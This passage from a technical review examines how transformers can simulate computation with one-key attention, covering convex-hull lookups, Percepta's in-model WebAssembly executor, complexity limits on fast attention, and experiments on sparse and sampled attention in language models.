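Brösamle and Eckstein estimate the running time of their Turing machine simulation. A transformer with L layers and vectors of length d takes about n²·L·d operations to process n tokens. In their simulation, n is proportional to the number of Turing machine steps t, while L and d grow with log N, where N is the largest number of tokens the model can handle. The total is therefore about t²·(log N)². If the model writes summaries and discards earlier tokens, it compares each query with only about s tokens, where s is the number of tape cells, and the total falls to about t·s·(log N)².

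A Turing machine that runs for t = 10¹² steps on s = 1,000 cells needs 10¹² operations. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the model with summaries needs about 10¹⁵ and the model without them about 10²⁴. Memory is much less of a problem, because the version with summaries stores only about s·(log N)² numbers. Brösamle and Eckstein attribute the remaining factor of s in the operation count entirely to attention, since the model compares each new query with all the keys in its context.

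One way to avoid the search is to fix in advance which positions each head reads. *Big Bird* (2020) proved that a transformer with such a pattern is Turing-complete, using only about n inner products for n tokens. However, the symbol the machine needs may lie outside the pattern, so the model has to gather it over several tokens. Once the model has generated i tokens, each machine step takes about √i more tokens. A run of t machine steps therefore takes on the order of t² tokens, so the total computation is no less than if the model had scanned every key.

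The queue machines of Li and Wang do better because their heads read at fixed distances, so the model generates each token in constant time regardless of context length. The only slowdown comes from the extra tokens described in the previous section. Li and Wang calculate that with 6,000 heads across all layers, a number within the range of current language models, each distance need only be twice the previous one, even for a memory of 2⁵⁰⁰ cells. A head that finds keys by their content needs a fast search instead of queues.

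### Looking up an index in two dimensions

Suppose a head has to find the value stored under index i. Give each index j the key (2j, −j²), and use the query (i, 1). The inner product is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is largest when j = i. For i = 5, the scores near the maximum are:

| Index j | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (4, −4) | (6, −9) | (8, −16) | (10, −25) | (12, −36) | (14, −49) | (16, −64) |
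| Inner product | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 16 |

The minus sign is essential. With +j² as the second entry, the largest index would always win.

Because the scores rise to the best key and then fall, comparing two neighbouring keys shows which side the best key is on. If the keys are indexed 0 to 7 and the best is at 5, the search can compare 3 with 4 and move right, compare 5 with 6 and move left, and then compare 4 with 5 and stop at 5. This takes three comparisons for eight keys and 20 for a million.

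The method extends to any set of two-dimensional keys through their convex hull, the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. The key with the largest inner product is the one farthest in the query's direction. This is always a corner of the hull, or one of two if they tie, so the search can ignore keys inside the hull. The scores rise and fall only once around the hull, so a binary search finds the best corner in logarithmic time.

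These keys always leave a gap of 1 between the best score and the next, but their entries grow quickly. A 32-bit floating-point number represents every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴, so some squared indices are rounded after index 4,096. With 64-bit numbers, this happens after about 95 million. The binary addresses of Brösamle and Eckstein keep the entries small but need longer keys.

### Percepta's program executor

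*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how the company Percepta used two-dimensional lookups to run programs inside a transformer. The model has seven layers of 18 heads, and each head's keys have two entries. Its weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C programs can be compiled to. Given a program in its context, the model generates a trace of the program's execution, using at most five tokens per instruction. To add 3 and 5, for example, it writes each number as that number goes onto the stack, then writes the sum, 8.

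The system updates the convex hull as each token arrives, so both updates and lookups take logarithmic time. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on a CPU. The model solved a hard Sudoku by Arto Inkala in under three minutes by running a compiled solver step by step. At 30,000 tokens per second, a model can generate 5.4 million tokens in three minutes, and full attention over a sequence that long would require about 15 trillion inner products in every head.

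Some heads in Percepta's executor use every key instead of retrieving one. They give all keys the same score and return the average value, and multiplying this by the number of tokens gives a running sum. The model uses these sums to track its place in the program and the height of the stack. These heads need no search, because software can keep a running total. But they are not tie-invariant, so they would fail with one-key attention.

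An independent rebuild suggests that the averaging is unnecessary. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes how a developer built it with an AI system in about a day and a half, working from Percepta's description alone. The developer found that reading the previous position, which takes only one key, was simpler than averaging and needed less computation. The model had 12 instructions and 964 parameters, and its traces matched a reference interpreter's token for token on every test program.

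With 50,000 stored entries, the fast search in the rebuild was 35 times as fast as a full scan. According to austegard.com, the speedup comes from the single peak in the scores, not from a small hull. The geometry supports this explanation, because all the keys (2j, −j²) lie on a parabola. Every key is therefore a corner of the hull, and the search can't discard any in advance.

Percepta's published code compiles programs directly into the executor's weights instead of training them, and *mlx-transformer-vm*, a port of that code, lists "analytical weight construction" among its components. A model trained as part of the rebuild learned to fetch both numbers from the stack perfectly but could not reliably add them. The executor is therefore good evidence about what fast lookups can support, but very weak evidence about what training would produce.

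Other rebuilds use the same idea. In *llm-as-computer*, oaustegard extends the first rebuild to 55 instructions and reports running 1.2 million steps in 0.56 seconds in Python, or 0.017 seconds in Mojo. *llm provable computer* keeps a separate history of writes for each memory address and retrieves the latest write.

Tzamos suggests building large language models from two-dimensional heads, with more heads to make up for the short keys. Such a model could also use top-k attention, because searching a set of nested hulls finds the k best keys in about k + log n steps. Tzamos says models with these heads are flexible enough to train efficiently, but leaves open how capable they would be at large scale.

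More heads cannot always make up for shorter keys. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna proved in 2025 that one head with full-length keys can perform a nearest-neighbour search among high-dimensional vectors, but a single layer of low-dimensional heads needs a number of heads that grows exponentially with the dimension. Percepta's executor avoids this problem because it looks things up by a single number, but a language model that searches for a passage with a similar meaning may not be able to.

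### Softmax attention with short keys

Fast algorithms also exist for softmax attention if d, the number of entries in each key, stays fixed as the context grows. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave the first that is faster than n² for every fixed d and remains fast when the scores are very large. Earlier algorithms needed small entries, so they could not handle the sharp weights of hard attention.

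Their method has three steps:

1. For each query, ignore all keys whose scores are more than about log(n/ε) below the best, where ε is the allowed error. Together these keys have almost no weight.
2. On the narrow range of scores that remains, replace the exponential function with a polynomial.
3. Expand the polynomial into terms that separate the query from the keys. The algorithm can then compute sums over the keys once and reuse them for many queries.

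If keys and queries are single numbers, the relevant keys for a query lie next to one another in sorted order, so sums stored in advance give the output in near-constant time per query. In a higher dimension d, the relevant keys fill a region of space, and adding up their contributions takes longer, about n^(2 − 1/d) in total for n queries and n keys.

In *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, Huang and Chen (2026) reduced the exponent to 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

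| Entries per key | Gupta and colleagues | Huang and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^1.50 | n |
| 3 | n^1.67 | n |
| 4 | n^1.75 | n^1.33 |
| 6 | n^1.83 | n^1.50 |
| 8 | n^1.88 | n^1.60 |
| 128 | n^1.99 | n^1.97 |

The exponents in the last column match the best known ones for finding the largest inner product for each of n queries. Huang and Chen also show that a faster attention algorithm would give a faster search. Suppose all vectors have whole-number entries, each key is its own value, and the scores are multiplied by β. The inner product of the attention output with the original query is then a weighted average of that query's inner products with all the keys, at most (ln n)/β below the largest. For a million keys and β = 30, the gap is at most about 0.46, so rounding to the nearest whole number gives the exact maximum.

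For keys with two entries, Huang and Chen's method can also prepare a fixed set of keys in near-linear time and then answer each new query in polylogarithmic time, meaning a fixed power of a logarithm. This partly answers Tzamos's open question of whether softmax can be as fast as hardmax in Percepta's system. The result covers only a fixed set of keys, but a model adds keys as it generates text. A standard technique should close this gap by keeping the keys in blocks whose sizes are powers of two, merging blocks as they fill up, and adding the sums from all blocks.

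None of this helps much with the heads of ordinary language models, which often have 128 entries per key. With 131,072 tokens, an exponent of 1.97 reduces the work by a factor of about 1.4. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and constants, which depend on the dimension and would more than cancel that reduction. Gupta and colleagues show that their algorithm also works for long keys if the matrix of all keys or all queries has low rank, meaning that its vectors vary in only a few directions. The rank would have to be very low, though, since even eight dimensions give an exponent of 1.60.

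### What is impossible on every input

The strong exponential time hypothesis, or SETH, concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k of them. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. SETH states that no algorithm is much faster for all k. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Nobody has proved SETH, but many results on the difficulty of other problems depend on it.

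*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* derives three limits from SETH. They apply when the number of key entries is a large enough multiple of log n and the entries may be as large as a multiple of √log n:

- No algorithm can approximate attention for n queries and n keys in n^(2−q) time, for any fixed q > 0. This holds for any error below 1/2 when all values lie between 0 and 1. (An error of 1/2 takes no work, because an algorithm can always answer 1/2.)
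- No preprocessing of the keys and values makes each later query take n^(1−q) time, even if the preprocessing takes time n¹⁰ or any other fixed power of n.
- Suppose one key is certain to have at least a share α of the softmax weight, such as 99%. Even then, no algorithm can preprocess the keys in polynomial time and later find a set of keys with that share in n^(1−q) time.

The third limit matters most for one-key attention. When one key has 99% of the weight, softmax and one-key attention give nearly the same output, so the only task is to find that key. An index that always found the best key in sublinear time would contradict SETH.

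These limits allow constant-factor savings. DeepSeek's indexer, for example, still scores every key but uses less computation to do so. The limits also allow methods that are fast on typical inputs and slow on unusual ones.

### How close pairs turn into attention

The proof starts from two sets of n bit strings. The task is to find a string in each set such that the two differ in as few places as possible, or nearly so. Rubinstein proved in 2018 that under SETH this cannot take much less time than comparing all n² pairs, even for strings whose length is only a multiple of log n. The paper shows how a fast attention algorithm would solve the task:

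1. Append to each string its complement, so that 10 becomes 1001 and 11 becomes 1100. Every string of the new length d now has exactly d/2 ones, and the inner product of two strings is half of d minus the number of places where they differ. For 1001 and 1100, this is (4 − 2)/2 = 1.
2. Turn one set into keys with value 1 and the other into queries. Add n dummy keys with score 0 and value 0.
3. Choose a threshold t. Shift and scale the scores so that pairs that differ in at most t places score at least 2 ln n, and pairs that differ in at least (1 + ε)t places score at most −ln n.
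4. Compute the attention output for each query. If it is close to 1, the query has a close partner, and if it is close to 0, it has none.

With n = 1,000, a single close key contributes at least e^(2 ln n) = 1,000,000 to the softmax sum, compared with 1,000 from all the dummies, so the output is more than 0.999. If every key is far away, each contributes at most 1/1,000 and all of them together at most 1, so the output is below 0.001. An algorithm with an error of 0.49 can still tell the two cases apart. Repeating the test for a logarithmic number of thresholds finds the smallest distance to within a factor of 1 + ε.

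The keys and values come from one set and the queries from the other, so an algorithm could preprocess the keys first. Rubinstein's bound also applies to algorithms that do this, and this is the second limit.

The proof of the third limit must also handle queries that might have many partners about equally close. Those partners would share the weight, and no single key would have 99% of it. The proof therefore makes several copies of the keys and shifts each key's score by a random amount. With high probability, one close key is far ahead of the others in at least one copy. A small set with the required share of the weight must contain that key, so it reveals a close pair.

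There are only n^C bit strings with C·log₂ n entries, so an algorithm with enough preprocessing time could store the answer to every possible bit-string query. In the theorem, C is chosen after the preprocessing time is fixed, and is large enough that the algorithm can't store all the answers in that time.

### Where the difficulty begins

The problem becomes much easier if either the length of the keys or the size of their entries grows more slowly than the theorem requires. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* cites algorithms by Alman and Song and by Schröder and Mackey that are accurate and take near-linear time in either case.

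Short keys can be hard too if their entries may be much larger. Gupta and colleagues prove under SETH that when entries can be as large as some power of n, attention takes nearly n² time once the number of entries per key reaches 2 to the power of a multiple of log* n. The function log* n is the number of times you must take the logarithm, starting from n, to get down to 1. With base 2, it is 4 for n = 65,536 (through 16, 4, 2 and 1) and 5 for larger n until n has nearly 20,000 digits. Huang and Chen note that a more recent lower bound for inner-product search extends the result to any key length that grows without limit, however slowly.

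A fast search is therefore guaranteed for entries of any size only if the number of entries per key stays fixed, and the guarantee is useful only if that number is small. A real model's keys do have a fixed number of entries, so these limits do not strictly apply to it. But for 128 entries, the guarantee is too weak to make a practical difference.

### Popular indexes on bad inputs

Practical search methods are not designed to be fast on every input. Besides hashing, Brösamle and Eckstein mention HNSW, an index that follows links between similar vectors. Users often report that search time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of vectors. If that held for the simulation with summaries, its running time would fall from about t·s to t times a power of log N.

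These methods are not guaranteed to return the best key. Brösamle and Eckstein also cite Indyk and Xu (2023), who report that the methods can run slowly in the worst case. An index can therefore stop early at the wrong key or take so long that it saves no time. RetrievalAttention's developers encountered both problems when they tested standard indexes.

A search that usually succeeds may be good enough for a language model, but a simulated Turing machine needs every lookup to succeed. If each lookup independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a run with a million lookups has only a 37% chance of containing no errors.

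### Whether the Turing-machine constructions need a general search

None of these papers addresses whether the best key is hard to find in the Turing-machine constructions. The argument below is an inference from those constructions, not a published result.

The hardness proof needs queries for which the best key is only similar to the query. Brösamle and Eckstein's heads never have to find such a key, although their keys lengthen in proportion to the logarithm of the context length, which by itself would suggest a hard case. A head that checks for a write to cell 1 at positions 4 to 7, for example, needs a token with exactly that address in exactly that range. If there is none, the head retrieves the marker at position 0, regardless of which other token comes closest.

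A lemma in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* supports this distinction. If strings count as close only when they differ in at most a small multiple of log n places, an algorithm can list all the strings that close to the query and look each one up among the stored keys in less than linear time. If only an exact match counts, the list contains just the query itself.

A dictionary, the ordinary data structure that finds an entry by its exact label, could therefore replace the search. Each kind of head would become simple:

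- A head that reads a known position can fetch the token there directly.
- A head that checks for a write can look up the pair of cell and range. When a token writes to a cell, the system adds one entry for each range that contains its position, or r + 1 entries in all.
- A head that reads from a marker can use the marker's stored position.
- A head with only zeros in its matrices can be skipped.

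Tie-invariance makes the second case work, since the dictionary only has to record that at least one matching token exists. A more direct design would store the latest write to each cell and skip the binary search. *llm provable computer* comes close to this by keeping a separate history for each address.

With dictionary lookups, most of the remaining computation is multiplying vectors by matrices inside each layer. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that this takes about n·L·d² operations, which is t·(log N)³ for the simulation. The lookups remove the factor of s and still give exact answers.

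The same reasoning applies to other constructions. Li and colleagues look up memory records by their exact binary address and take the latest one, which a dictionary can also do. Merrill and Sabharwal's position vectors have four entries, but the last two are the first two with their signs reversed, so the vectors are effectively two-dimensional. One more entry, which gives later writes priority, makes them three-dimensional, and near-linear methods still exist in three dimensions.

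This shortcut depends on knowing what each head does. Someone who compiles a program into weights knows when a head matches addresses, and can replace its search with a dictionary lookup. A general index receives only lists of numbers, with no description of the head's purpose. Training doesn't provide that description either, and the best key for a learned query may match it only approximately.

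## What trained models do when attention is cut to a few keys or one

Heads in language models are trained with softmax over every key, unlike the heads in the Turing-machine constructions. In experiments, these models keep most of their accuracy when each head attends to a few dozen to a few hundred keys, but they fail when each head attends to only two. Models whose heads attend to few keys during training can work with fewer, and some small graph models have worked with one.

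### Cutting trained models down to two keys

*Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (Lee, Delacour and colleagues, 2026) applied top-k attention to every layer of two language models without retraining them. The models were an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K mathematics problems each model solved.

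| Keys per query | Llama 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 23.9 |
| 8 | 41.3 | 72.3 |
| 16 | 62.9 | 82.5 |
| 32 | 72.5 | 86.2 |
| 64 | 76.1 | 86.8 |
| 256 | 78.2 | 88.2 |
| All | 78.1 | 88.8 |

A problem and its answer take only about 350 tokens with the Llama model and 1,600 with the DeepSeek model, so 64 keys are 18% of the text for Llama and 4% for DeepSeek. With two keys, both models did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With 32 keys, the Llama model scored within half a point of full attention.

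Lee and colleagues did not try k = 1, which would presumably do no better than k = 2. The collapse shows that the heads of these models depend on combining several values, but two keys could still be enough for a model trained to use only two.

### Sampling keys instead of taking the best ones

Lee and colleagues mainly propose replacing the top keys with a random sample. Their method computes the exact softmax weights of all keys, draws S keys with probabilities equal to those weights, and averages their values. Because it still scores every key, it saves work only in reading the values. MagicPIG also samples keys, but it uses hashing to avoid scoring them all.

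Independent draws can pick some keys too often by chance. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues lay the weights end to end along a line of length 1, cut the line into S equal parts and pick one random point in each part. In the four-key example from the second section, position 1 comes first on the line and holds 76% of the weight, so with S = 4 at least three of the four draws return it. The systematic version uses a single random number to put the point at the same place in every part.

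With 128 draws per query, the Llama model matched full attention on four tasks with prompts of 32,768 tokens:

| Task | Full attention | 128 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the most frequent words | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Retrieving facts hidden in a long text | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Questions that need one passage | 64.0% | 64.4% |
| Questions that need several passages | 58.8% | 60.2% |

The margin of error is about 4 points on each of the two sets of questions, so a small loss could go unnoticed. The model also read the prompt with full attention and sampled only while generating its answer of at most 64 tokens. Attention ran 1.5 times as fast, and generation as a whole ran about 1.23 times as fast.

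The 128 draws reach fewer than 128 different keys because keys with large attention weights are drawn repeatedly. On prompts of 8,192 tokens, 128 systematic draws reached an average of 36 different keys.

Lee and colleagues compared sampling with top-k attention at 8,192 tokens, this time using the sparse method for the prompt as well. With 64 keys or draws, the Llama model scored as follows:

| Method | Frequent words | Hidden facts | One passage | Several passages |
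|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 98.5% | 94.6% | 71.8% | 68.6% |
| Top-k | 93.1% | 92.6% | 65.6% | 60.8% |
| Independent draws | 92.5% | 94.0% | 64.6% | 63.4% |
| Systematic draws | 96.3% | 94.1% | 71.8% | 67.2% |

Systematic sampling performed better even though it read fewer keys, with 64 draws reaching only about 22 different ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the answers, especially to questions about several passages, depend on information outside the top keys, which only sampling can include. This can't be the whole explanation, because independent draws can also include those keys and did only about as well as top-k. Spreading the draws evenly over the weights seems to matter just as much.

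On the short GSM8K problems, top-k solved 62.9% and systematic sampling 44.6% with 16 keys, but the two methods were nearly equal with 64 or more. Lee and colleagues did not compare them at 32,768 tokens.

### One random key in one layer

Lee and colleagues also tested a single draw per query in one layer at a time, leaving the other layers at 16 draws in the DeepSeek model and 256 in the Llama model. Some layers worked almost as well with one random key. In the Llama model, only the first layer was extremely sensitive to this change, while in the DeepSeek model layers 12 to 18 of 28 were.

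They then let a learning algorithm divide 224 draws among the 28 layers of the DeepSeek model, using only the accuracy on GSM8K training problems as feedback. It gave the most draws to the first and middle layers. Accuracy on the test problems was 66.1% with this division, up from 52.5% with eight draws in every layer. The same division also helped on MMLU.

This is the closest any of these experiments on language models comes to one-key attention, but the key is sampled and may not be the best one. In the four-key example, the softmax output is 5.39. A one-key head always returns 6, the value of the best key. A single random draw returns 6 about 76% of the time, 2 about 19%, 9 about 5%, and very occasionally 5. Its average equals the softmax output, but its typical error is 1.7, compared with 0.6 for the best key.

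Using only the best key gives the same error every time, whereas the errors from random keys partly cancel when many heads and tokens contribute to an answer. In the majority head, for example, many random draws together estimate the fraction of 1s, but a one-key head with a fixed tie rule always returns the bit at the same position. A layer that works with one random key may therefore fail with only its best key, or the reverse. The two methods agree only when one key has nearly all the weight.

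### Training with one key

De Schouwer and colleagues trained small graph transformers with k from 1 to 100 on four tasks: classifying images, identifying the type of a malicious program, labeling regions of an image and predicting what a peptide does. Each score uses the task's usual scale and is the average of five runs. Higher is better.

| k | Images | Malware | Image regions | Peptides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
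| 1 | 74.4 | 93.0 | 35.6 | 60.6 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 92.9 | 37.7 | 63.0 |
| 5 | 75.1 | 93.5 | 37.3 | 64.7 |
| 20 | 75.1 | 93.3 | 35.8 | 65.3 |
| 100 | 75.7 | 93.4 | 36.9 | 65.3 |

Training with one key per query (k = 1) lowered scores by about 5 points on peptides and 1 point on images. On the other two tasks, the differences were too small and irregular to show a trend. On the malware task, each training epoch took 22 seconds with k = 1 and 666 seconds with k = 100.

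These models never collapsed as the language models did, but besides attention, each layer has a message-passing network that also moves information between neighbouring nodes of the graph. The comparison does not include a model without attention, so it doesn't show how much the single key contributed.

De Schouwer and colleagues also measured how these models would spread their attention if softmax covered all nodes. In malware graphs with more than 1,000 nodes, the 200 highest-scoring keys would hold only half the weight, and reaching 80% would take about 1,000 keys. This is probably because keys just outside the top k have no effect on the output during training, so high scores for them are never penalised. A model can therefore learn to work with few keys without learning to concentrate its softmax weights.

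None of these experiments tests one-key attention throughout a large language model. Such a test would have to train the model with one key per head, since reducing k afterwards mostly measures how much the model relies on the number of keys it was trained with. Training with one key is difficult because a small change in the parameters usually doesn't affect which key is selected, and when it does, the switch is abrupt. The selected key also always has an attention weight of 1, so the queries and keys get no signal from ordinary gradient-based training. DeepSeek avoids this problem by training its indexer separately.

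### A sparse model and its dense predecessor

DeepSeek compared its first sparse model, V3.2-Exp, with V3.1-Terminus, the dense model it came from. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to match the combined attention weights of the main heads. It then limited each query to 2,048 keys and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

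The two models performed similarly on standard benchmarks and had nearly equal ratings on ChatbotArena, where people compare answers from different models. In outside evaluations on long texts, the sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and did better on several measures in Fiction.liveBench.

This is good evidence that a large model can switch to 2,048 keys without much loss on the tasks people usually measure. It doesn't show that sparse attention improved the model, because the extra training could have raised the scores or hidden a small loss from sparse attention. Training the dense model further on the same 944 billion tokens would have separated these effects. The comparison also doesn't test whether a model can learn equally well with sparse attention from the start, since V3.2-Exp began with heads trained using full attention and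 an indexer trained to imitate them.

### Why softmax heads spread out as the context grows

The number of keys a head needs can also grow with the length of the text. Suppose one key scores D higher than all the others, which tie. With n keys, softmax gives the best key a weight of

e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

Each added key increases the denominator but leaves the numerator unchanged, so the weight approaches zero unless D also grows. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, calls this attention fading and proposes multiplying the scores by s · ln n, where each head learns its own s. The table uses D = 5 and s = 0.43, as in one of Nakanishi's examples.

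| Keys | Weight of the best key, softmax | Weight of the best key, Scalable-Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 99.96% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | More than 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | More than 99.99% |

With Scalable-Softmax, the best key's weight approaches 1 as the text grows if its score exceeds the next highest by more than 1/s, which is about 2.3 in this example. If all scores lie within 1/s of one another, every weight approaches zero. The same model can therefore have some heads that retrieve one key and others that average over many. The multiplier grows at the rate that Yang and colleagues found sufficient for imitating hardmax when the gap between scores stays constant.

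Nakanishi found the logarithm by experiment. He trained a model with 162 million parameters and, along with its weights, learned a separate multiplier for each context length from 1 to 1,024, shared by all heads. The multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. This suggests that training benefits from keeping attention sharp and that ordinary softmax makes this difficult.

Models trained with Scalable-Softmax reached a slightly lower training loss than an ordinary model of the same size, by about 0.008. Their loss stayed low on texts up to about 10 times the training length of 1,024 tokens, while the ordinary model's rose noticeably. They could still retrieve a fact hidden in a text of that length reasonably well.

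To prepare the models for longer texts, Nakanishi slowed the rotations that encode position, without further training. This harmed the ordinary model even on short texts, so part of its disadvantage on long texts may come from the rotations rather than from fading. Using Scalable-Softmax from the start of training helped most. Switching to it for the last eighth of training helped almost as much, and switching after training helped less.

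Top-k attention also limits fading, because the keys it leaves out get no weight. With 2,048 keys and D = 5, the best key gets 6.8% of the weight however long the text becomes. With only one key, that key gets all the weight.

### Depth, precision and summaries in the Sudoku experiments

The theory of one-key simulation predicts that a model needs more layers for longer contexts, and that summaries limit this increase. Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether trained models follow this pattern. Their models use ordinary softmax attention over all keys, so the experiments are relevant to depth, precision and context length but don't test one-key attention.

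The task was to imitate a program that solves hard Sudoku puzzles by trial and error. At each step the program picks the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, writes down the cell and those digits, and tries the smallest. A line such as "(5,2) 1 6" means that the cell in row 5, column 2 can hold 1 or 6. The program goes back to the last cell with an untried digit if it reaches a dead end. To reconstruct the current grid, a model must find the latest valid line for each cell, much as the simulated Turing machine must find the latest write.

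Brösamle and Eckstein trained one group of models to write the whole search as a single chain of thought, and another to write a summary after about every 512 tokens and continue from the summary alone. These models had vectors of 512 entries and eight heads per layer, and most trained on 20 billion tokens.

With summaries, six layers were enough, and additional layers helped little. Without them, six-layer models trained on searches of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on searches much shorter than that. Adding two layers fixed this, but making activations more precise did not. Training the six-layer model on 50 billion tokens helped on shorter searches, but accuracy still fell sharply on longer ones. Brösamle and Eckstein caution that longer runs with other training settings would be needed to show that six layers are too few.

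The trained models do not use the construction from the Turing-machine theorem, because they have only eight layers. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, the construction needs 43 layers, including 14 for the binary search that finds the latest write. The experiments measured only whether the final solution was correct, so they don't show how many keys the heads relied on.

Summaries also let the models run much longer computations than they had seen in training. A larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, trained on searches of at most 4,096 tokens and solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take one to nine million tokens each. It could do this because hard puzzles need longer searches but no larger grid, so every segment stays about as long as those in training.

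### Whether sparse attention explains the lag of open-weight models

Ding suggests that sparse attention is holding back open-weight models. The theorem on Andreev's function, which requires a model to compute an address and then look it up, offers a possible mechanism, but it sets no limit for models with dozens of layers. The evidence from real models is only that the timing overlaps. Most large open-weight developers adopted sparse attention between September 2025 and October 2026, and Ding sees their progress slowing from mid-2026.

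Ding measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the most capable open-weight models an average of three months behind the best closed models, or about 7 points on the index. For the period from January 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points. Ding estimates a lag of six months for late 2026, but only for open-weight models with sparse attention.

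Three of the six developers that Ding lists, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI, adopted sparse attention only between August and October 2026, too late to have caused a slowdown that began in the middle of the year. It is also unclear whether there was a slowdown. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) described the previous two months as "a breakout period for open source AI". It named GLM 5.3, which uses sparse attention, and Kimi K3, which predates Moonshot AI's switch.

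The AI newsletter Interconnects says the gap on the same index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a range that includes all of Ding's figures. Lags in months are also hard to measure precisely. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score often got lucky. If benchmarks include more closed models than open ones, this luck makes the closed models look further ahead. It is also unclear whether to assign a lag to the date when the closed model reached the score or the date when the open one did.

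Ding concedes that differences in computing power, reinforcement learning data and later training "certainly play a role". *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives nearly the opposite explanation for the lag. In December 2025, before the other five developers had adopted sparse attention, DeepSeek wrote that the gap already seemed to be widening. It blamed the inefficiency of full attention on long sequences, too little computation in the later stages of training, and open-weight models' weaker performance as agents. On this view, sparse attention should help open-weight developers by making long training runs feasible.

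If the theorem's mechanism caused the lag, the lag should be largest on tasks where a model must gather information from a long context to work out what to read next. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where such tasks are common. But it also lists about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, which has no obvious connection to that mechanism. Ding also assumes, without giving evidence, that the leading closed models don't use sparse attention.

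DeepSeek compared two of its own models and found no substantial loss. This comes closer to testing the suggestion than any comparison between companies, but sparse attention could still harm models in ways the comparison missed. Ding notes that models could lose performance because key selection is difficult to train, even when suitable weights exist.

A controlled test would train pairs of models from scratch at several sizes. The two models in each pair would differ only in their attention, with the same data and later training. The test would compare them on long tasks that require increasing numbers of rounds of gathering and lookup. Since sparse attention mainly saves compute, the test should also include a sparse model that uses the saved compute for more training. Training more models with smaller values of k, down to 1, would show how few keys a language model can learn to use.
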